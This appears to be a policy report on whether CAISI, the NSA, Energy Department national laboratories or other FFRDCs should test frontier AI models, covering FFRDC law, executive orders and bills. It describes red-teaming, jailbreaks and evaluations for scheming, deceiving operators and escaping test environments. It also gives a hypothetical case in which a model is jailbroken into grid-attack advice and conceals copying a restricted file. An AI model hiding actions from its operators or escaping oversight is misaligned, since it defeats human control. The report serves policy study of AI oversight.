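# National laboratories and federally funded research centers as standing capacity for testing frontier AI models

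## What national laboratories and federally funded research centers are

National laboratories and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are research institutions funded by the United States government. Outside organizations run all but one of them. The government set up some of the best known, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, during the Second World War to help develop the atomic bomb. Today the centers work on subjects as varied as cancer, astronomy and air traffic control. Several have classified buildings, very large computers and staff with security clearances.

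Those assets have made them candidates for the newer job of testing frontier AI models (the models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time) for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers, the companies that build such models, already test their own products. People disagree about who in or near the government should be able to check them, and whether that ability should be permanent or can be assembled when a problem arises. Some would give the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, together with the National Security Agency (NSA). Others prefer the Department of Energy, to which the national laboratories belong, or independent FFRDCs. Much of the disagreement depends on what the law lets these institutions do and whom they answer to.

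### The legal form of an FFRDC

"Federally funded research and development center" (FFRDC) is a legal status based on an agreement between a sponsor and an operator. The sponsor, a federal agency, funds the center and sets its purpose. The operator, a university, company or nonprofit, runs the center under contract and employs its staff. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report, Gallo (2026) traces the arrangement to a wartime belief, still common, that the government is too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. Because the staff work for the operator, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them.

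The rules for FFRDCs are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing. They were in section 35.017 for decades. In 2025 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began rewriting the whole FAR and moved the FFRDC rules to a new Subpart 35.4.

Under the FAR Council's new *FAR Overhaul*, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research or development need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. A written agreement between the sponsor and the center states the center's purpose, whether it may work for anyone else, and who owns what if the relationship ends. The agreement lasts at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it any number of times, for up to five years each. Before each renewal, the sponsor reviews whether the need still exists, whether another source could meet it, and whether the center has remained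 objective and able to respond quickly. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

An FFRDC has closer access to the government than an ordinary contractor does. It can see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and use government employees, facilities and equipment. In return, it must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, such as an operator selling the AI product that its center is testing. This independence protects the center's judgment from commercial interests and, one hopes, from pressure to reach a convenient answer, but it is fairly narrow because the sponsor still sets the center's purpose and pays for most of its work.

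The special access covers data that the government and its suppliers hold. Subpart 35.4 does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased AI model, so a center that wants to test one needs the developer's consent or some other legal authority.

An FFRDC must not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, and it cannot bid against other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. It can work for an agency other than its sponsor if the sponsor allows it, the private sector does not otherwise offer the work, and the work fits the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. CAISI could therefore pay a national laboratory to test a model without becoming its sponsor, though it would have to give the Energy Department documentation about competition with private industry. This requirement matters because companies and nonprofits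 already sell or offer model testing.

Creating a new FFRDC takes more steps. The sponsor must verify that existing sources cannot meet the need, publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action (unless a law requires the action), and make sure the government has enough expertise to judge the center's work. It must also notify the White House science office and get the agency head's approval. The same conditions apply if a sponsor changes the basic purpose and mission of an existing center. Under a separate statute, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA must each report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending Defense Department appropriations on operating an FFRDC that did not exist before June 2, 1986.

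### What the overhaul changed

The rewrite left the structure alone and mostly shortened the language. The older text, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, contains the same special access, the same duty of objectivity and the same encouragement of long relationships. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, does reveal a few differences of substance:

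- The old policy was that it was "not the Government's intent" for FFRDCs to use their privileges to compete with the private sector. The new text says they "must not". This is a smaller change than it looks, since the old rules already required each sponsor to bar its center from bidding against other organizations for federal work.
- The old text gave for-profit organizations as an example of possible outside clients. The new one drops them and keeps other federal agencies, state and local governments, and nonprofits. The list is only illustrative, so the deletion does not by itself forbid a center to work for a developer.
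- For a new center, the sponsor now needs to publish at least one notice 90 days ahead, where the old text referred to notice requirements elsewhere in the FAR.

The new text already governs most practice, although it is not yet a final rule and its wording could still change. Agencies have adopted it through "class deviations", agency-wide departures from the codified FAR. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, instructs its purchasing staff to follow the new Part 35 instead of the codified one. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 35* stays in effect until the department rescinds it or the regulations incorporate it. The council published its formal proposal for Part 35 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues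 Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

### The national laboratories

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, all listed in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). Sixteen are FFRDCs. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the department runs with its own federal staff.

Three of the sixteen are weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency inside the department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. They work with Restricted Data, which is nuclear weapons information classified under the Atomic Energy Act. Ten others, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, come under the department's Office of Science and do mostly unclassified research, although some also have large national security programs. The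 remaining three (Idaho, Savannah River and the National Laboratory of the Rockies) focus on energy technology and the cleanup of nuclear sites.

Describing "the labs" as a single resource, as some proposals do, can obscure this variety. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory does not, even though they have the same legal form and parent department.

### MITRE, RAND and the other operators

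MITRE and RAND are nonprofit corporations that each operate several FFRDCs and also do other work. People often call them FFRDCs, though strictly the term applies only to the centers they operate. The *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) keeps, has 41 centers, six of them operated by MITRE and four by RAND. The examples below come from that list.

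| FFRDC | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Triad National Security, LLC | Department of Energy |
| Sandia National Laboratories | A subsidiary of Honeywell | Department of Energy |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Department of Defense |
| Center for Communications and Computing | Institute for Defense Analyses | NSA |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | MITRE | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce Department |
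| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | RAND | Department of Homeland Security |

The ban on competing for federal contracts applies only to the FFRDC, so the parent organization can compete in its other business. The special access to government data also belongs to the FFRDC, and RAND does not have it when a foundation pays for a study. A proposal for "RAND" or "MITRE" to test models is therefore clearer if it names the part of the organization that would do the work and the sponsor. The NSA and the Commerce Department each already sponsor a center on the list, and Commerce has co-sponsored a second, MITRE's Center for Enterprise Modernization, since August 2022.

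The centers also differ in their work, and only some are set up for hands-on technical testing. Gallo reports that 26 of the 41 are research and development laboratories; ten are study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy; and five specialize in systems engineering, which includes testing whether complex systems perform as they should.

University-affiliated research centers (UARCs) resemble FFRDCs but are a separate category. There are 15, including the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and all have sponsors in the Defense Department. Like FFRDCs, they have long relationships with their sponsors and access to sensitive information. But a UARC must be part of a university, must have education in its mission, and has more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. A university can also operate an FFRDC, as Carnegie Mellon does.

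### Size

The 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, and the federal government paid $31.3 billion of it, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* breaks down the federal funding by agency. The Department of Energy supplied $18.2 billion, the Defense Department $7.1 billion, and the Commerce Department $102 million, about a third of one percent of the federal total.

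Staff numbers are rougher. The US Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that never became law, states in its findings that the 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. That figure covers every field from accelerator physics to reactor design, so it gives little indication of how many people could test an AI model at short notice. The Software Engineering Institute, a single specialized center, is much smaller. It has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which proposes a new AI center for the Commerce Department.

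### What testing a frontier model involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. At a minimum, testers need an account to send the model requests, as a customer would. They can learn more if the developer also provides a version without the usual refusals, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer, so developers guard them closely.

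Testers then have to turn a worry into tasks. The 2024 bill listed several for the Energy Department to assess, including help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats, help with malware, deception of human operators, and autonomous action that conflicts with human intentions. Testers can assess some of these with written questions that have known answers, but others need a practical exercise. To find out whether a model can attack a power company, for example, testers might build a copy of the company's network and let the model try to break in. For biology, they may want to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. One way is to give the model to one group of volunteers, give another group only ordinary resources, and compare how far each gets on a safe substitute task. In red-teaming, which is less scripted, experts try whatever they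 can think of to draw harmful output or behavior from the model, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around its safeguards.

A first attempt often understates what a model can do, so testers try to draw out its full ability, a step called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, supply software tools, allow more time for reasoning and run the same task many times. With enough access, they may also train the model further on similar tasks. Elicitation takes skill, and a reassuring result is less reliable if testers do it poorly. If a model fails to break into a test network after two days of careless prompting, a determined attacker might still succeed with it.

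A program can grade some tests, such as whether the model reached a particular file on the network. It is much harder to check automatically whether a long set of laboratory instructions would work, so testers need biologists who have done similar procedures. In nuclear weapons design, the correct answer may be Restricted Data, in which case only people with the right clearance can grade the test.

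Finally, the testers write a report, which should describe the tasks, their access to the model, how much effort they put into testing, and how confident they are in the results. The developer needs the details in time to fix any problems before release. Government officials may need a classified version, and the public version should leave out anything that would help an attacker.

None of this requires the government to train its own frontier model. According to the Federation of American Scientists, building an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while experiments on existing models need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, depending on the size of the effort.

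### Standing capacity

Standing capacity means having staff, facilities, contracts and model access all in place before anyone urgently needs them. The staff include people who can elicit a model's capabilities and grade the results, engineers who keep the computers running, and someone who can deal with developers. The facilities include computers that testers can get time on and, for some subjects, classified rooms. The contracts specify which agency may assign work, who pays, and who sees the results. Model access means working arrangements with each developer, including secure ways to receive a model before its release.

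An existing national laboratory or FFRDC has a head start on the first three because it already has employees, buildings and a sponsor, but these do not by themselves give it standing capacity for AI testing. A laboratory with thousands of cleared physicists but no agreement with any developer would have to negotiate access during a crisis. Excellent access would not be enough either if a small office had only six overworked testers.

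Setting up a new center takes even longer. The Commerce Department published its first notice for its cybersecurity FFRDC on April 22, 2013, and awarded the contract to MITRE about 17 months later, on September 24, 2014.

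## The view that CAISI and the NSA should lead, with the laboratories assisting

The main practical reason for CAISI to keep the lead is that testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, and CAISI has agreements with five developers. Currently, CAISI deals with developers and runs unclassified tests, the NSA decides whether a model's hacking ability crosses a classified threshold, and the national laboratories lend specialists. Supporters of CAISI would give it more money and a firmer legal basis.

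### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Most documents about it use the name CAISI.

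CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the terms in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before release, assess them again afterward and do related research. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

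Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that testing will take place in such environments, but NIST's wording seems only to allow it.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. This is good evidence that CAISI has access to models but weaker evidence of the evaluations' quality, because NIST reports only the total, not the time or effort behind each one. CAISI also tests some foreign models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which require no agreement because anyone can download their weights.

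The agreements are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original two did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer. Five developers are now covered, but others, such as Meta, are not.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and coordinates with the Energy and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies and others. Its examples of risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The limit to unclassified work matters for the national laboratories because CAISI would need the Energy Department's help to test for nuclear weapons knowledge, much of which is Restricted Data.

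### The TRAINS taskforce

The government already has a body for arranging such help, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute launched on November 20, 2024, and chaired. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten national laboratories among the first members: the three weapons laboratories and Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. The Defense Department (including the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also joined.

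The members agreed to lend expertise, equipment and other resources. Together they would develop new evaluation methods, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming, in areas including nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

TRAINS still exists. In May 2026 NIST updated its copy of the launch notice, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, to add that the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI and had participants from more than 10 agencies. NIST also wrote in its announcement of the May agreements that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

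The national laboratories' contribution through TRAINS is less clear. The launch notice covers plans and membership, and the May announcement does not indicate how many of the 40-plus evaluations involved a national laboratory. Neither mentions money for the laboratories' time or power for CAISI to assign their staff. If the Energy Department needed the same staff for other work, CAISI would presumably have to wait.

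### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The NSA's part comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending computer networks. Section 3 is about frontier models. It gave three officials 60 days to set up a process: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of Defense (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). The process works as follows:

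1. The agencies develop a classified way to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, along with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
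3. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". Conditions protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against insiders who might leak or steal the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

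Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or any requirement for government permission before a release, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. But according to the same analysis, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may make developers less willing to refuse the voluntary process.

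Only cyber capability makes a model "covered". A model that gave dangerous help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside Section 3, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also does not specify which tests the government should run during the 30 days or which agency should run them.

The order does not mention the Energy Department. The three lead officials may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so the national laboratories could take part, but the officials do not have to include them. In May, NIST presented CAISI as industry's primary government contact for testing. Four weeks later, Section 3 of the order gave Commerce a modest role, making its Secretary, through NIST's director, one of several officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

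The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics, or a start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not published the framework on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is also unclear whether the framework gives the national laboratories any work.

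### The 2024 and 2026 memoranda

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI for national security, which does give the Energy Secretary a task. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA to work with industry to improve the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. The work could include joint testing, research and technical support. The task is mainly to protect AI systems, though, and joint testing for security need not include measuring whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

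It is unclear whether Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI is still in force. The TRAINS launch notice cites it as the source of the taskforce's government-wide approach. The Congressional Research Service records that Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but its account of NSPM-11 does not mention the 2024 memorandum. The answer may not matter much for TRAINS, since the taskforce was still growing more than a year into the new administration.

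### The argument for one coordinating body

Testing a frontier model requires people who understand nuclear weapons, pathogens, power grids and hacking. They work in different laboratories and agencies, and few of them work mainly on AI. A coordinating body can borrow a virologist for a month without employing one for years. At the launch of TRAINS, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the institute's role as centralizing expertise that already existed across the government.

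Coordination also helps developers. If CAISI, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security each asked for an unreleased model, a developer would have to negotiate three sets of security and confidentiality terms, and more people could leak something. Using one body would still carry a security risk, because a single store of sensitive model details is an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service raises that risk about federal systems under the order.

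A third benefit is consistency. If one team chooses the tests and the amount of elicitation, officials can compare this year's model with last year's, or an American model with a Chinese one. NIST has long experience with measurement, and its AI center is now writing guidance for other testers, including a draft released for public comment on November 24, 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

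CAISI has already borrowed outside capacity by working with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Their test, DualChem, has 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, and the partners keep them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test, and the best were right about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. CAISI gained a test that it might have struggled to build alone, but the help came from a company rather than a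 national laboratory.

The main argument for having the NSA lead tests of cyber capabilities is secrecy. A public benchmark could reveal which attacks the government knows how to carry out or detect. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning this.

### Who supports it

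The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for this work when CAISI announced its May agreements. The group also praised the voluntary approach, which suits companies that would rather avoid binding rules.

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3952, which would write NIST's AI center into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored the bill. Without such a law, a future administration could rename the center again, change its mission or close it.

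Cantwell went further in October 2026 with a six-point framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST would set standards for frontier models, including for catastrophic risks such as loss of control. The government and third parties would conduct "continuous" testing of models subject to the standards, and independent auditors would check whether developers complied. The framework has no legislative text yet, and its enforcement mechanism is undecided, though a committee aide said it could include civil or criminal penalties.

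The aide also suggested how to divide the testing. Testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. This division seems sensible. It would give the national laboratories the important but limited job of testing for weapons risks, while others examined many of the ways a model might escape human control.

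These endorsements all concern CAISI or NIST, and none supports the NSA's power to decide which models are covered. Under Cantwell's plan, unlike the present arrangement, developers could not opt out of the testing.

### The auditors that developers will hire

Some outside checking may soon come from auditors that developers hire themselves. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list xAI in place of SpaceX). The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to dates, which appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

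| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

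The controls should, among other things, keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Cantwell's aide thought a similar area might suit third-party testers. If the auditors do this work well, CAISI could spend more time on weapons and cyberattacks.

The auditors should not be counted as government capacity, however. Each developer chooses its own auditor, and Stan notes that the audits have no deadline. None of the five commitments requires auditors to hold clearances or share their results with CAISI. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, is not among the six developers.

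The accord has given developers more offices to deal with. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies to settle the dates. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is building a system through which developers would report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer might therefore discuss a biology test with CAISI, a hacking test with the NSA and an accident with Michael's office, whereas supporters of CAISI describe a single coordinator.

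### The objection about secrecy

Hickok mainly objects that an intelligence agency will make important judgments about AI models that almost nobody can check. The order does not require unclassified reports to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Outside researchers and smaller developers cannot learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok suspects that developers whose staff lack clearances may not even learn how their own models were judged.

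The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the concern that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Among other changes, it proposes using FFRDCs as assessors, with cleared agencies still making the final decision.

Secrecy has also affected CAISI. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that Cairncross, citing national security, directed CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. Hickok calls this censorship of a civilian agency whose work is supposed to be public. The restriction does not seem to be total, because NIST has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and continues to publish guidance on testing methods.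 But there is little public information about what CAISI has found in unreleased American models.

The objection to secrecy is weaker for test questions and attack methods, which have to stay private because publishing them would make the tests stop working and might help attackers. It is much harder to see why the government must hide the whole framework, including which agencies take part and how a developer can dispute a result. Publishing those parts would let Congress see whether the government is using the national laboratories it already pays for.

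### The objection about size and money

The other common objection is that CAISI is too small for the job. In its proposal for a new Commerce Department center, the Federation of American Scientists accepts that CAISI provides a base of expertise, but argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to do everything the administration wants. The federation has an obvious reason to stress CAISI's shortcomings, since it is proposing a new center, but CAISI's supporters have a similar worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed the change from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, said the challenge for lawmakers was to ensure that CAISI had enough resources and authority.

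The executive order does not solve this problem, because its new duties depend on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what resources are available for technical work such as the benchmark, or who should do it. Borrowing specialists from the national laboratories would let CAISI employ fewer of its own, but someone would still have to pay for their time. Commerce provides well under one percent of federal research funding for FFRDCs, while the Energy Department provides more than half. Unless Congress changes the budgets, CAISI will depend on the Energy Department's willingness to pay for any large amount of laboratory work.

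Borrowing can also be slow. DualChem appeared 20 months after CAISI and Scale announced their partnership, although later tests may go faster now that the partners have produced one. Under the executive order, the government gets a covered model for 30 days at most. A national laboratory could help in that time only if it had the test, computers and cleared staff ready when the model arrived.

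## The view that the Department of Energy should run the testing

Supporters of this view argue that the Department of Energy should run the testing because it already oversees weapons laboratories, classified computers and thousands of scientists, resources that CAISI has to borrow. They have made this case mainly through bills in Congress. Between 2023 and 2025, the proposals expanded from shared test facilities to a program that would be mandatory for large developers.

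### The TEST AI Act and the Department of Energy AI Act

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the TEST AI Act in October 2023 with another Democrat and three Republicans. His office's summary, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, claims that the Department of Energy has the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency and is the only one with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced systems. But building a frontier model takes far more computing than testing one, so other agencies may be able to test these systems even if only the department could build them.

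As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) would have made NIST, not the Department of Energy, responsible for establishing "testbeds" (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests), in coordination with the Energy Secretary. A memorandum between the Commerce and Energy Departments would have given NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities, with a classified testbed if necessary. A committee version from December 2024 would have had NIST and the Energy Department jointly lead a pilot program, but focused it on AI that federal agencies use or are considering. Luján's next bill, the U.S. Congress' *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), returned the lead to NIST and covered only measurement standards for agencies' AI. None of these versions would have required developers to submit frontier models.

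Senator Luján's office said in 2023 that he had developed the bill after months of discussion with NIST, the Energy Department and several laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos in his own state. The laboratories know better than anyone what they can do, but they also stood to gain work from the bill.

The Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, would have given the department a larger role. Its findings cite the 40,000 laboratory staff, the NNSA's data on strategic weapons, and the NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which provides classified and unclassified computing to maintain the nuclear stockpile. These findings are the sponsors' assertions about the department as a whole, and they do not estimate how many people or how much computer time would be free for testing models.

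The bill would have required the Energy Secretary to run a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary, the Director of the NSA and others. This would have reversed the arrangement in TRAINS, which Commerce's AI center chairs with the Energy Department's assistance. According to US Congress records, the original text also authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, at least eight AI centers at national laboratories and the hiring of at least 500 researchers. Most of this was for using AI in the department's own work, and the text reserved no specific sum for the risk program. It also placed no duty on developers. A Senate committee approved an amended version in November 2024, but the bill went no further.

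### What S. 2938 would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the missing duty in September 2025 in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which 10,000 chips each performing a thousand trillion operations a second would reach in about 116 days. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The threshold would be slow to change if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

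A covered developer would have to participate in the department's evaluation program and give the Secretary whatever materials the program needs. On request, these could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software people use to access it, and details of its design and training. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both. "Deploy" means giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, so it includes publishing the weights but not using the model inside the company. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

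The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to establish the program, which would have to do the following:

- offer standardized, classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident"
- use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and jailbreaks at least as strong as those expected in the real world
- arrange classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations, as far as feasible
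- give each participant a formal report on the risks and safety measures it has identified
- recommend ways to contain those risks

An adverse incident could be a loss of control, a risk that an adversary will turn the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, or "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the system's designers or operators. The term also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, which would be much harder to measure in a laboratory.

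Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results, and could suggest a new agency. The program would also develop options, including nationalization, for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

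The bill names no national laboratory, authorizes no money and sets no pass mark. Permission to deploy a model depends on participation and disclosure, whatever the tests find. Some coverage, such as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, instead describes safety criteria that a model must meet before release.

### One imagined model in the program

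Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, just as a developer finished training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer would have to participate in the program immediately, but the department would have until April 1 to set it up. The bill has no transition rule for those three months, so the developer could not be sure whether it was allowed to release the model in February.

In April the Secretary asks for Finch's weights, code and training records, and Larkspur delivers them. The department might send the nuclear questions to Los Alamos and the hacking tests to another laboratory. In June a red team finds a jailbreak that makes Finch give useful advice on damaging a power grid. In another test, Finch copies a restricted file and conceals this from its operator. The department describes both problems in a formal report and recommends fixes.

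Larkspur could then release Finch without fixing anything. It would face no penalty under the bill, because it took part in the testing and gave the Secretary what he or she requested. The findings would help shape the oversight plan due on December 27, but Finch's customers might never hear of them because the testing is classified.

Refusing to hand over the weights would be riskier. If Larkspur refused and sold access to Finch for 100 days, the fine would be at least $100 million. Larkspur could also use Finch only internally, to write code for the next model. That would not count as deployment, although the general duty to participate might still apply.

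### The 2026 letter and the bill's prospects

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that groups of AI agents had recently hacked public websites and systems, that Congress could not wait much longer, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." About a week earlier, several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees had publicly warned of existential risks from AI, reviving interest in several AI bills.

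The request had little chance of quick success. As Solender notes, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. By October 1, Hawley was also promoting a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

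The bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (wtfvote.us, 2025) lists no step for S. 2938 after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, has since put forward her own framework. If S. 2938 has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

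### A narrower bill for nuclear risks

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a more modest version in July 2026. Their ATOMIC Act would have the department use the national laboratories to test advanced models for nuclear risks only. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) lists what would count as an incident, including giving useful help with acquiring a nuclear weapon, generating Restricted Data, and scheming that involves nuclear facilities.

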